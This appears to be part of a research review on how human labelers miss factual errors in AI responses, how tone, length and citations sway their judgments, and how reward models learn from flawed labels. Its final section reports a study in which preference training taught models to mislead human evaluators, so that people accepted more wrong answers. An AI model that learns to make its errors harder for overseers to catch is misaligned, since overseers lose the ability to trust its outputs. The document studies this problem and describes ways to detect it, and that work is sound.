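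| Found no error | 120 sections (14%) | 172 sections (21%) |
| Disagreed with each other | 22 sections (3%) | 66 sections (8%) |
| First-pass labeler passed what the adjudicator rejected | 70% of judgments | 64% of judgments |
| First-pass labeler marked what the adjudicator passed | 3% of judgments | 5% of judgments |
| Agreement where two people adjudicated | 81% of 114 sections | 67% of 203 sections |

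When first-pass labelers and adjudicators disagreed, the labeler had nearly always passed something that the adjudicator rejected. By the medical experts' verdicts, this happened 27 times as often as the reverse. GPT-5 couldn't fully replace the labelers, because in 21% of cases it passed a section in which a medical expert found an error.

The adjudicators disagreed quite often. Medical experts disagreed on 22 of the 114 sections that two of them reviewed. Their alpha was 0.05, and the fact-checkers' counts give an alpha of about 0.15. These values are low partly because adjudicators rarely found no error, but raw agreement was also modest for a review that researchers often treat as final. If one expert adjudicated every section, a second expert might disagree with about one in five verdicts.

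Incomplete labels can make a good checker look inaccurate. When Cecil and Freedman scored GPT-5 against only the sections on which all first-pass labelers agreed, 2% of its flags counted as correct, compared with 90% after the medical experts' adjudication.

The 83% in the table isn't an error rate for medical chatbots, because Cecil and Freedman chose these sections for suspected errors. No adjudicator looked at the other 907 sections, nearly all of which the labelers and GPT-5 had passed. Also, 140 of the 541 answers came from prompts that asked the model to include a factual error.

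Whether some errors count as missed also depends on the standard used. The first-pass instructions did not require labelers to check references or mark missing information, but adjudicators sometimes counted problems with either as errors. The first-pass labelers had therefore not necessarily overlooked these problems. Among the sections in which medical experts found an error, 21% had a comment about citations and 22% had one about missing information.

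The labelers' overall ratings are more relevant to preference labels, since a labeler who compares two responses also judges each as a whole. An answer's accuracy rating had a correlation of only −0.39 with the share of its sections that contained errors. When an answer had one or two sections and every section contained an error, labelers most often rated it "fully accurate".

### Errors in published labels

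Incomplete or wrong labels also turn up in datasets that researchers rely on. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) audited 1,749 items from 14 datasets in which the label records whether a document supports a statement. Checking everything by hand would have taken too long, so they first had four AI models judge each item. At least one model disagreed with the original label on 40% of the items. Three AI judges then discarded the disagreements that rested on poor reasoning, which left 344 items.

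Two of the researchers reviewed each of these, taking about four minutes per item. They concluded that the original label was wrong in 117 cases, the model was wrong in 68, and the other 159 had no clear answer. At first, they agreed only 52% of the time, so they went back over 171 cases to separate careless mistakes from real ambiguity.

The counts before and after the audit imply that more than half of the 117 wrong labels were rejections of statements that the document supported. An audit that only looks for missed errors will leave these false alarms in place. The method of Seo and colleagues also left an item unreviewed if the original labeler and all four models passed the same error, so the 117 wrong labels (6.7% of the items) are probably a minimum.

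Cecil and Freedman re-examined 124 sections from MedExpert, a dataset of expert-labeled chatbot answers about pregnancy and young people's mental health, and found both missed errors and false alarms in the labels. GPT-5 had flagged 65 sections where the published labels recorded no error, and medical adjudicators found an error in 51 of them (78%). In the other 59, the published labels recorded an error but GPT-5 had found none. The adjudicators confirmed only 32 of these errors.

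Some of the 51 newly found errors were minor or arguably outside the scope of MedExpert, such as misclassifying cheese in advice on what to eat during pregnancy. Others could do harm, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, a test that takes fluid from around the fetus.

*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) describes a similar result for DeFacto, the dataset of corrected news summaries, whose labelers often left errors out of their explanations. The researchers had a model propose as many candidate errors as possible and had people reject the false ones, which raised the number of recorded errors by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131.

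### Help from a model, and its risks

Most of these projects relied on a model to point people towards errors. Whether this improves the labels depends on how many real errors people find with the model's help and how many false suggestions they accept.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained a model to write critiques, short comments that each point out a flaw in a summary. To know in advance what some of the flaws were, they asked labelers to write misleading summaries with a flaw that was hard to notice, and to record the flaw. Other labelers then listed all the problems they could find. Half worked alone, and half saw eight critiques from the model.

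Labelers who worked alone found the hidden flaw 27% of the time, and those with critiques found it 45% of the time. The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether each problem the labelers listed was valid. The valid share hardly changed, at 73% without critiques and 71% with them. But labelers listed more problems when they had critiques, and the figures imply that valid problems per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 and invalid ones from about 0.23 to 0.39. The extra valid problems seem worth the extra invalid ones if someone reviews the lists afterwards, but this is less clear if nobody does.

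Even with help, the labelers missed more than half of the hidden flaws. The model dates from 2022, and current models would presumably write better critiques, but they also write summaries whose flaws are harder to find. Saunders and colleagues saw both effects as their models grew larger. They first tried helping labelers compare answers, but found that task harder to work with, so their results don't directly show how much critiques would improve preference labels.

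People also accept suggestions that are wrong but plausible. In one of the stories used by Subbiah and colleagues, a woman named Margaret curses a man, and his daughter Hope lives under the curse. GPT-4 suggested that a summary was wrong to call Hope a victim, because Margaret had cursed Hope's father. The labelers agreed, even though Hope says in the story that Margaret "cursed me to this life". The tables imply that labelers with GPT-4's suggestions rejected 15 of the 36 summaries that the merged labels marked as faithful.

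Experts are open to the same influence. In Cecil and Freedman's study, medical experts found an error in 65% of cases before reading comments from labelers and GPT-5, and in 85% afterward. In 12% of cases, they first answered that they needed to do more research, but they called nearly all of these errors after reading the comments. Many of the comments may have been right, but an expert who needed more research and then accepted a comment may just have trusted it. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) also reports that a model's reasons and highlighted passages can sway adjudicators, especially if the original labels give little detail.

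A model can also propose labels instead of critiques, leaving people to correct them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied this with 2,784 people, who checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers presented each figure as an AI's answer but had planted the errors themselves. People caught 82% of the misspelled or mistyped figures and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for which figures count.

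Participants who had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggested one rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and a statistical model that adjusted for personal characteristics found no difference. The paper's abstract nevertheless presents the drop in rejections as a harm, because these participants accepted more wrong suggestions.

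People with a more favorable view of AI accepted more of the wrong figures. Offering a bonus to the most accurate participants made no clear difference. Everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so it didn't measure how many errors people would have caught without them.

Model suggestions also make agreement harder to interpret. If two labelers accept the same wrong suggestion, their agreement goes up. Beck and colleagues warn that studies of suggested labels often measure quality by agreement, and may overestimate quality for this reason. Shared suggestions may also have raised the kappa of 0.73 among reviewers of the expanded DeFacto labels.

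### A procedure for finding missed errors

These results suggest how to organize the labeling of mixed responses so that fewer errors get through. The projects above used many of the following steps, though none combined them all:

1. Several labelers mark errors independently, before they choose a response and before they see anyone else's marks or a model's suggestions. They quote the evidence for the claims they pass as well as for those they reject, so that passing a claim isn't the easier option.
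2. Other people and at least one model search separately for candidate errors. The model's instructions should favor proposing too many, since a later step removes the false ones.
3. Adjudicators review every candidate, including errors that only one labeler marked. They record a verdict before reading the arguments for it, then look for evidence in the source text or in an agreed set of references.
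4. Adjudicators also review a random sample of the passages that nobody marked.
5. The organizers plant known errors among the responses and count how many the labelers find.
6. Adjudicators mark a claim as unresolved if the evidence doesn't settle it or if they still disagree after discussion.

Only the random sample can reveal natural errors that everyone has missed, and it has to be fairly large. If adjudicators checked 100 of the 907 remaining sections in the medical study and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, or some 27 sections.

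*AudioProcessBench* (2026), a dataset of errors in reasoning about audio recordings, spot-checked items on which two model labelers had largely agreed. Its two human reviewers agreed on the position of more than 95% of the errors, and the paper treats this as a sign that agreement between the models is reliable. A better test would have been the share of items in which the reviewers found an error that both models had missed.

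Planting some false suggestions among the candidates would also make sense, because an adjudicator who accepts many of them is probably relying more on the arguments than on the evidence.

### Planted errors: a worked example

Suppose the organizers plant 20 errors in a batch of responses, and the labelers find 12. The labelers' catch rate is 12/20, or 60%. In the same batch, they report 60 errors that nobody planted, and adjudicators confirm 45 of them. If the labelers catch natural errors at the same rate as planted ones, the estimated number of natural errors is

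$$\hat{N} = \frac{\text{confirmed errors}}{\text{catch rate}} = \frac{45}{0.60} = 75$$

so they missed about 30. Dividing the 60 reported errors by the catch rate would give 100, which is too high because 15 of the reports were false alarms. The rule for counting an error as found must also be the same for both kinds. If a natural error counts only when two labelers mark it, a planted one should too.

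Twenty planted errors give a very rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 39% to 78%, which puts the number of natural errors between 58 and 116. With 200 planted errors and 120 found, the range for natural errors would be about 68 to 85.

A larger problem is that planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. At the catch rates Beck and colleagues measured, 45 confirmed errors would imply a total of 55 if all were mistyped figures, and 145 if all depended on understanding the rules. The organizers should therefore plant several kinds of error and estimate each kind separately.

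Errors that a model writes on request are a particularly doubtful substitute for natural ones. Chen and colleagues trained a detector on a dataset of such errors, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99.6%. Similar detectors trained on natural errors scored only 66% to 67%. The requested errors look natural to people, so labelers may not catch them as easily as the detector did. If they do, the catch rate will be too high, and the estimate of missed errors will therefore be too low.

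A model may also fail to plant the error. In 35 sections, neither the labelers nor GPT-5 found the error that Cecil and Freedman expected from the prompt. Some of these sections might not have contained an error, so Cecil and Freedman sent all 35 to adjudication. It is safer to reuse natural errors that adjudicators confirmed in earlier batches, provided the labelers haven't seen them. The organizers then have to remove the planted responses before anyone trains on the labels.

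Two independent searches can give a similar estimate without planted errors. In the story study, the sentence-by-sentence labelers caught 24 of the 43 unfaithful summaries that the researchers found, or 56%. If they caught 56% of all unfaithful summaries, the 35 they caught in total imply that there were about 63, close to the 60 in the merged labels. But both groups easily found the obvious errors, which raises the overlap and lowers the estimate. Biologists who count animals by marking and recapturing them have the same problem when some animals are easier to catch than others.

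### Claims that stay unresolved

Some claims still have no settled answer after this work. When Seo and colleagues sorted their 159 unclear cases by cause, 38% came from documents with incomplete or indirect information and 30% from wording with more than one reasonable meaning. Another 20% depended on outside knowledge, such as knowing that the Red Devils are the football club Manchester United, and 10% on how exact a number had to be. A written rule could settle many of the cases about knowledge and numbers in advance, but it would help much less where the document is incomplete.

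Adjudicators who have the same evidence may still read it differently and leave a label unresolved, which is different from finding that there isn't enough evidence. It helps to record which happened, because more searching may settle a lack of evidence, while a difference in reading calls for a clearer standard. The study of how model suggestions sway adjudicators attributes many of their disagreements to different ideas of what counts as a hallucination.

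Some projects remove the cases they can't settle. *AudioProcessBench*, for example, discarded an item if three human labelers all gave different labels. This produces cleaner labels, but for an easier set of cases than the project started with. Removing or correcting doubtful items can also change conclusions. After Seo and colleagues removed some doubtful items and corrected others, MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth in their ranking.

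In a preference pair, an unresolved claim should count neither for nor against the response that contains it. If the two responses could differ in accuracy only on that claim, the labeler can still prefer one for its clarity or coverage, but should record that accuracy wasn't the reason.

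## What sways labelers who do not check the facts

A labeler who doesn't look up a claim has to choose a response using only what is on the page: how confident the text sounds, how long it is, how well it is written and whether it cites sources. Several groups of researchers have studied how much these features affect the labels, either by varying them or by measuring them across thousands of votes.

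### Which errors lower an overall score

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested which errors an overall score reflects, using 900 responses to requests for a news summary, a product description or instructions for a task. Four models of the time wrote most of the responses, and the rest were reference texts from the original datasets.

One group of labelers checked each response for ten types of error: harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, acting like a person or offering things a chatbot can't do, repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, wrong format, irrelevance, factual errors, inconsistency with the request, and self-contradiction. A separate group rated the same responses from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. If $e_k$ is 1 when the first group marked error type $k$ and 0 when it didn't, the researchers' regression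 predicts the second group's score as

$$\text{score} = b - \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k e_k$$

Each weight $w_k$ estimates how many points a response loses for that type of error. The researchers used a Lasso regression, which penalizes large weights, so types of error with little effect get a weight of zero.

Six types had some weight. Refusal had the most, while factual errors and inconsistency with the request had much less. The four types with no weight were also the rarest, but rarity doesn't explain the low weight of factual errors, which labelers marked more often than refusals for all four models and for the reference texts.

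The low weight could mean that people noticed false statements and forgave them, or that they didn't notice them. The regression can't distinguish between the two because it uses the errors labelers marked, not the errors the responses actually contained.

### A bad impression spreads to the factuality rating

To check that labelers were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues included "distractors", responses the same model had written for a different request. For example, a recipe might appear under a request for a product description. Labelers rated the distractor below the other response in the pair more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were reading.

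As expected, labelers rated the distractors worse on relevance and on consistency with the request. They also marked the distractors more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, although there was no reason for the distractors to contain more false statements and the instructions told labelers to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. Labelers did not rate the distractors worse on repetition, refusal or format.

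The researchers suspect that labelers let an early opinion of a response influence their other judgments. The crowd labelers in *SummEval*, who tended to give a summary similar scores for every quality, may have done the same. A separate question about accuracy is therefore less useful than it looks, because the answer can still partly reflect the labeler's overall impression. Labelers may also mark true claims as false when a response starts badly.

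### Confident and cautious responses

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to be cautious and uncertain, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", to be authoritative and persuasive, or to use very simple or very complex language. The models produced 1,500 responses. Separate groups of labelers marked errors, gave overall scores, and rated how assertive and complex each response was.

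An instruction about tone might also change how many errors a model makes, so the researchers checked a sample of 300 responses themselves. The table excludes refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, according to labelers | Factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
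| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Labelers undercounted factual errors in every row, especially in the assertive responses, where they reported errors at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate. Labelers found assertive responses more accurate than cautious ones, but the researchers found them less accurate, partly because the cautious responses tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

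Labelers were instructed to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. But they earned £0.60 to check a pair of responses for every type of error, which is less than three minutes' work at the median pay of over £13 an hour. Labelers in the Japanese study by Niwa and colleagues needed about three minutes for a single claim.

Labelers also missed repetition, which people can notice without looking anything up. They found it in 1.2% of assertive responses, while the researchers found it in 10.5%. For responses in complex language, the figures were 3.2% and 15.2%. Lack of time to search therefore doesn't fully explain what labelers missed, and a confident or learned tone probably makes people read less critically.

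The percentages imply that the researchers checked only about 50 to 60 responses for each instruction. Their 24.6% is apparently 14 out of 57 (95% confidence interval about 15% to 37%), and their 12.5% is 6 out of 48 (about 6% to 25%). The sample is too small to establish that the assertive responses contained more errors, or that labelers undercounted errors in the cautious ones, but the undercount in assertive responses is too large to be chance.

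The researchers also acted as their own experts, and admit their labels are not strictly unbiased. All the models date from 2023, and a brief search found no repeat of the experiment with newer ones. Current models probably make fewer factual errors on requests like these, but labelers may not catch a larger share of the errors that remain.

Across all these responses, overall quality correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). People may rate a response highly because it sounds confident, or they may perceive better responses as more assertive. At the same quality score, Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Command 52B, which Cohere fine-tuned on preference scores without reinforcement learning. Hosking and colleagues take this as evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality, but they call it preliminary because the two models'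 training also differed in other ways.

### False answers against short or clumsy ones

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, knew which answers were false because they had planted the errors. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways and edited the answers where necessary. Six versions had about 100 words: a correct answer, one with a minor factual error, one with several minor errors, one with several major errors, one with spelling mistakes and one with bad grammar. The other six were of the same kinds but half as long. They compared every version with every other version for the same question, in both orders, which gave 5,280 pairs.

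The major errors were obvious. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

On Mechanical Turk, 377 people judged the pairs and had to wait at least 20 seconds before answering. Another 20 people, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged 200 of the pairs. Wu and Aji call them experts, although they were not specialists in the questions' subjects.

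The researchers turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess that works much like the Bradley–Terry model. If two versions have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected share of wins for A, counting a tie as half a win, is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

The table applies this formula to the published ratings. All the answers are the longer versions unless it says otherwise.

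| Comparison | Crowd labelers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct beats correct but short | 67% | 68% |
| Correct beats bad grammar | 61% | 58% |
| Correct beats several major errors | 59% | 83% |
| Several major errors beats correct but short | 58% | 31% |
| Several major errors beats bad grammar | 51% | 22% |

Crowd labelers and experts valued length and grammar about equally, but the experts penalized factual errors far more. So the crowd labelers apparently failed to notice or mind the errors, rather than having an unusual taste for long answers. The experts' figures are rough, because some versions appeared in as few as 28 of the pairs they judged.

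Wu and Aji then asked for separate ratings of accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy alone, the crowd labelers still rated the short answers with several major errors almost as high as the short correct answers (955 versus 963). Like the distractor test, this result suggests that asking people about accuracy doesn't make them check the facts.

### When a response admits its falsehoods

The crowd labelers had no warning that an answer was false. In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) showed people two versions of a response, one with its false statements marked and one with them unmarked. According to the abstract, 61% of users preferred the unmarked version.

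The researchers also compared a confident falsehood with an admission of not knowing the answer, and 69% of users preferred the falsehood. Users who did not already know the answer were choosing between a response that might be right and one that gave no answer.

When users also had to judge whether statements were true, both preferences fell slightly but remained high. This is unsurprising for the confident falsehoods, because asking people whether a statement is true doesn't give them a way to recognize a falsehood that shows no sign of being false.

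A reader may reasonably wonder why a response includes statements it marks as false, and prefer the version that doesn't raise the question, so the 61% doesn't necessarily show that people like being misled. The paper's experiments had 300 participants in total, so small differences between conditions mean little.

### Citations that don't support the claim

The closest work on newer models deals with citations. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected over 12,000 votes on 13 models with web search in the spring of 2025. Visitors to a part of the Arena website asked two of the models questions and voted for the better response. In the site's general ranking, as an earlier section explained, preference correlates only weakly with factuality.

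The researchers added features of the responses to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(r_A - r_B + \sum_k \beta_k d_k\Big)$$

Here $d_k$ is the normalized difference between the two responses on feature $k$, such as length, and $\beta_k$ is how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The coefficient was 0.33 for length and 0.21 for the number of citations. For simple factual questions, the length coefficient was 0.16.

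For about 800 conversations, a language model also judged whether each cited page supported the claim it was attached to. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. A response with a one-unit lead in either kind has a 57% chance of winning against an otherwise equal response. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Some irrelevant citations linked to loosely related pages, and others were attached to claims that differed subtly from the source, which a reader could discover only by opening the page.

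This is a correlation, so responses with many irrelevant citations may have won for some other reason. Two randomized experiments give better evidence about cause, though they measured trust instead of preference. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 people in the United States answers from Google's AI Overviews, with or without references. References increased trust, and invalid or invented ones increased it as much as valid ones. Highlighting the model's level of certainty reduced trust, even when some of the highlighting indicated high certainty.

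*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions each and rated its answers. Some answers came with links taken at random from other people's questions. People trusted these answers less than those with valid links, but more than those with no links. One citation raised trust as much as five. People checked the citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any. The random links may have lowered trust because people could see at a glance that the addresses were off topic, a mismatch that might not be obvious with an invented reference.

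Specialists seem to be harder to sway. *SciArena* (2025) collected researchers' votes on answers to scientific questions. The researchers tended to vote for answers with supporting citations (coefficient 0.16) and against those with irrelevant or contradicting ones. The coefficient for length was 0.14, less than half of Search Arena's. A language model again decided which citations were supporting.

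In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed 12,249 of these votes, holding more features constant, including how much content was unique to each response. Researchers were 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose a response for each standard deviation increase in its number of citations, and slightly more likely to choose one that cited a wider variety of sources. Length no longer had a reliable effect. Since the votes came from the same platform, the apparent influence of length depends partly on which other features the analysis includes.

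In a smaller set of 169 pairs, people with doctoral-level training penalized responses whose citations didn't match their reference lists, by about 10 points per standard deviation. The penalty is sensible, but it doesn't show that they opened the sources, because the mismatch is visible in the response itself. Hou and colleagues warn that experts also judge citations by shortcuts. Four open AI models that judged the same pairs did not penalize mismatches to a comparable degree, so using them as labelers would remove this check.

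### Telling useful prose from mistaken trust

People can have good reasons to prefer a confident response. A direct answer is quicker to read and easier to act on, and a response that hedges every sentence doesn't help the reader find the doubtful one. When Hosking and colleagues told models to be cautious, refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. One cautious model, asked how to make sloe gin, replied that it didn't know much about it and described how to make ordinary gin. A labeler would be right to mark that response down. Confidence can also be useful evidence if a model sounds surer when it is more likely to be correct, although a hidden instruction that sets the tone in advance weakens the link between tone and accuracy.

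A correlation such as the 0.68 above combines the real value of confident prose with the mistaken trust it produces. To separate them, researchers can write four versions of the same response: true and confident, true and plain, false and confident, false and plain. If $q$ is the average rating, the penalty for an error in tone $t$ is

$$D_t = q_{t,\,\text{true}} - q_{t,\,\text{false}}$$

If people simply like confident prose, a confident tone should raise the ratings of true and false versions equally and leave $D_t$ unchanged. If the tone also makes errors harder to notice, $D_t$ will be smaller for the confident versions. To test this, the tone has to change while the claims stay the same. Replacing "is" with "may be" changes both, because it weakens the claim. Li and Aral kept the text of each answer fixed and varied only the references and other cues.

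Another approach is to give half the labelers a verified verdict on each claim before they compare the responses. Suppose one response is confident but contains an error, and the other is plain and accurate. If 60% of the uninformed labelers and 35% of the informed ones choose the confident response, then 25 points of its support depended on labelers not knowing about the error. The informed labelers who chose it knew about the error and still found the response better, perhaps with good reason.

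Both groups should answer a question about accuracy before they choose. In the 2023 study, labelers who had checked for errors gave overall scores that followed nearly every type of error more closely than the separate group's scores did. Unless both groups answer the same question, researchers can't tell whether the informed labelers chose differently because of the verdicts or because someone had drawn their attention to accuracy.

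Neither design shows whether the clearer response helps anyone. To find out, researchers would have to give each person one of the four versions, then test what they learned or ask them to make a decision. People should remember and use the true claims if confident prose has real value, and would repeat the false ones if it leads them to trust the response mistakenly.

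## What models learn from labels that miss errors

A labeler may choose the worse response by misclicking, or because its confident tone hid an error. The two labels look identical, but they affect training differently. Misclicks don't favor any kind of response, so they tend to cancel out over many labels. When a confident tone hides errors, the mistaken labels consistently favor confident responses.

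### Random and systematic mistakes

Suppose that careful labelers would prefer response A to response B 90% of the time, and that random slips reverse 25% of the labels. A then wins

$$0.75 \times 0.90 + 0.25 \times 0.10 = 0.70$$

of the comparisons. It is still ahead, and would be at any rate of slips below 50%. The gap between the two Bradley–Terry scores shrinks from 2.2 to 0.85, and it takes about nine times as many labels to establish with the same confidence that A is better. But enough labels will establish it, and anyone who knows the rate of slips can work back to the original 90%.

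Now suppose that A is true but plain, and B is false but attractive. B wins 70% of comparisons when the labeler doesn't see its error and 10% when the labeler does. If labelers catch the error with probability $c$, then

$$P(B \text{ wins}) = 0.7\,(1-c) + 0.1\,c = 0.7 - 0.6\,c$$

B wins most comparisons whenever labelers catch fewer than a third of such errors, and collecting more labels then makes a majority for the wrong response more likely. If labelers catch 25% of the errors, B wins 55% of comparisons. A majority of 101 labels would then favor B about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 labels would almost always favor it.

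Catch rates this low occurred in the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, where labelers found 27% of the hidden flaws on their own and 45% with a model's critiques. At those rates, B would win 54% of comparisons without critiques and 43% with them, so the critiques would reverse the ranking.

The threshold of one third depends on how attractive the false response is and how much labelers mind the error. If B wins with probability $u$ when its error is unseen and $s$ when it is seen, B comes out ahead if

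$$c < \frac{u - 0.5}{u - s}$$

When labelers always reject a response after seeing its error ($s = 0$), catching half of the errors is enough, however attractive the false response is. When they still choose the response 30% of the time after seeing its error ($s = 0.3$) and $u$ is 0.9, they have to catch two thirds of the errors.

Hiring more labelers helps correct occasional mistakes by individual labelers, but not a mistake that most labelers share. Ziegler and colleagues' labelers rewarded copied sentences, so more labels from the same people would have taught the model to copy more reliably.

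### When guessing pays

Missed errors also affect how many doubtful claims a response contains. Suppose that a response earns 1 point for each claim labelers accept and loses 3 points for each claim they catch as false. If a claim is true with probability $p$ and labelers catch false claims with probability $c$, adding the claim changes the expected reward by

$$p + (1-p)\big[(1-c) - 3c\big] = 1 - 4c\,(1-p)$$

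Adding a claim raises the expected score when $p > 1 - 1/(4c)$, where $p$ is the probability that the claim is true and $c$ is the share of false claims that labelers catch. At a catch rate of 20%, even a claim that is certainly false gains 0.2 points on average. At 50%, a claim raises the expected score if it is more likely true than false. The required probability rises to about 69% at a catch rate of 80%, and to 75% if labelers catch every false claim.

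Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a similar rule for grading tests. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, so answering pays only if the chance of being right is above $t$. For a threshold of 75% the penalty is 3, as in the example above. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which doesn't match its own formula.)

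Most tests have no such penalty. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, so a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues found this kind of grading in nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scoring guide under which "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who optimize models for these scores are rewarding guesses, and that adding a few special tests for hallucination won't change this unless the main tests change too.

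In most of these tests the grader has the correct answer, so a penalty would remove the incentive. Human labelers, however, can penalize only the errors they catch. If they catch 20% of errors, the penalty for a caught error would have to rise from 3 points to 19 to keep the threshold at 75%. If they also mark 5% of true claims as false, a true claim would then earn nothing on average.

The points in this example are invented, and real preference labels don't assign points to individual claims. Training makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of text that earned more reward, but the model doesn't calculate these odds before it writes. If labelers accept most false claims and like detailed responses, the rewarded text will include doubtful details.

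These errors can arise without preference training. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that a model would produce some false statements even if it had learned only from accurate text, because some facts follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before preference training. The labels then affect which of these errors become rarer.

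### What reward models pick up

Researchers can test directly whether a reward model's scores respond to errors. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers improve summaries with the smallest edits they could make. Their larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and the smaller one 79.4%. A separate group of people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time. Along with the earlier test in which the researchers swapped people's roles, this shows that labels on whole summaries can train a reward model to respond to quite small changes in meaning. But the labelers chose what to edit, so the test covers only faults that labelers notice.

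The reward models were also biased toward longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. This bias matters for mixed responses because the simplest way to correct one is often to delete the false claim, which makes the response shorter.

The reward model's accuracy at predicting labels held back from training rose by about 1.1 percentage points when the number of training labels doubled, and by about 1.8 when the model's size doubled. A reward model that reproduced the labelers' shared mistakes more closely would also score higher on this measure.

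Training too hard against a reward model exposes its faults, as Stiennon and colleagues found when they weakened the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The summaries improved with light training, but after much more, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

Labelers could see this problem because it came from the reward model judging summaries differently than they did. Labeling the new summaries and retraining the reward model can correct such differences, but another round of labels won't reveal an error that the labelers themselves miss.

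#### RewardBench 2

To test reward models on facts, researchers need labels that don't come from ordinary preference votes. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a factuality test with 475 prompts from real users. Each prompt has four responses, one accurate and three inaccurate, and the reward model has to score the accurate one highest. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Some responses came from models told to make subtle factual errors. Two language models independently judged each response, and the researchers labeled it accurate or inaccurate only if both agreed.

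| Model | Type | Factuality score |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit (Qwen2.5-72B) | Language model as judge | 87.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama-3.1-8B) | Reward model | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Language model as judge | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Language model as judge | 75.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Language model as judge | 67.4% |

The first and last rows show the highest and lowest factuality scores among the 21 leading models in the paper. These results are from 2025, and newer models may well do better. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page lists results for 188 systems and classes the benchmark as not saturated, meaning scores can still improve.

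Even the best model in the table chose an inaccurate response for about one prompt in eight. The test is easier than comparing mixed responses because one of the four responses is always supposed to be accurate, so a reward model doesn't have to rank a response with a wrong main answer against one with two wrong details. If both judges missed an error, the response containing it counts as accurate.

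*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) uses both the original RewardBench and RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models notice subtle errors in content when the response containing them has a more polished style. That is closer to the choice between a plain, true response and an attractive, false one, although only 129 of RM-Bench's 1,327 queries are ordinary chat.

The choice of training labels seems to affect factuality scores. When Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models, one preference dataset gave better results on factuality and another on safety and staying on topic. Combining the two gave the best average.

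RewardBench 2 scores predict how well a reward model picks among responses much better than they predict its results in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven other tests, mostly on mathematics, code and following instructions. The average quality of their choices had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores, and scores on the factuality part were the most closely related. In reinforcement learning runs with 17 reward models, those scoring anywhere from 50 to 68 overall gave similarly good results. Some with high scores gave poor results, mainly because they had started from a different model than the one being trained.

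### Training that makes errors harder to catch

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether preference training changes how often people catch a model's errors. They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all its tests (34 on average). Both tasks used small open models with 7 billion parameters.

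The researchers trained two versions of the reading model. One used a reward model built from Arena votes, and the other used a reward model built from the judgments of people who had evaluated similar arguments with no time limit. For programming, they had too few human judgments to build a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. People in a pilot study had checked programs in much the same way.

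Wen and colleagues then recruited 35 people with experience in reading and answering questions, and 10 students with experience in Python. These evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions in each task, without knowing whether the model had produced them before or after training. They had three minutes for each reading answer and ten for each program, and were paid more for correct judgments.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
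|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments with no time limit | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
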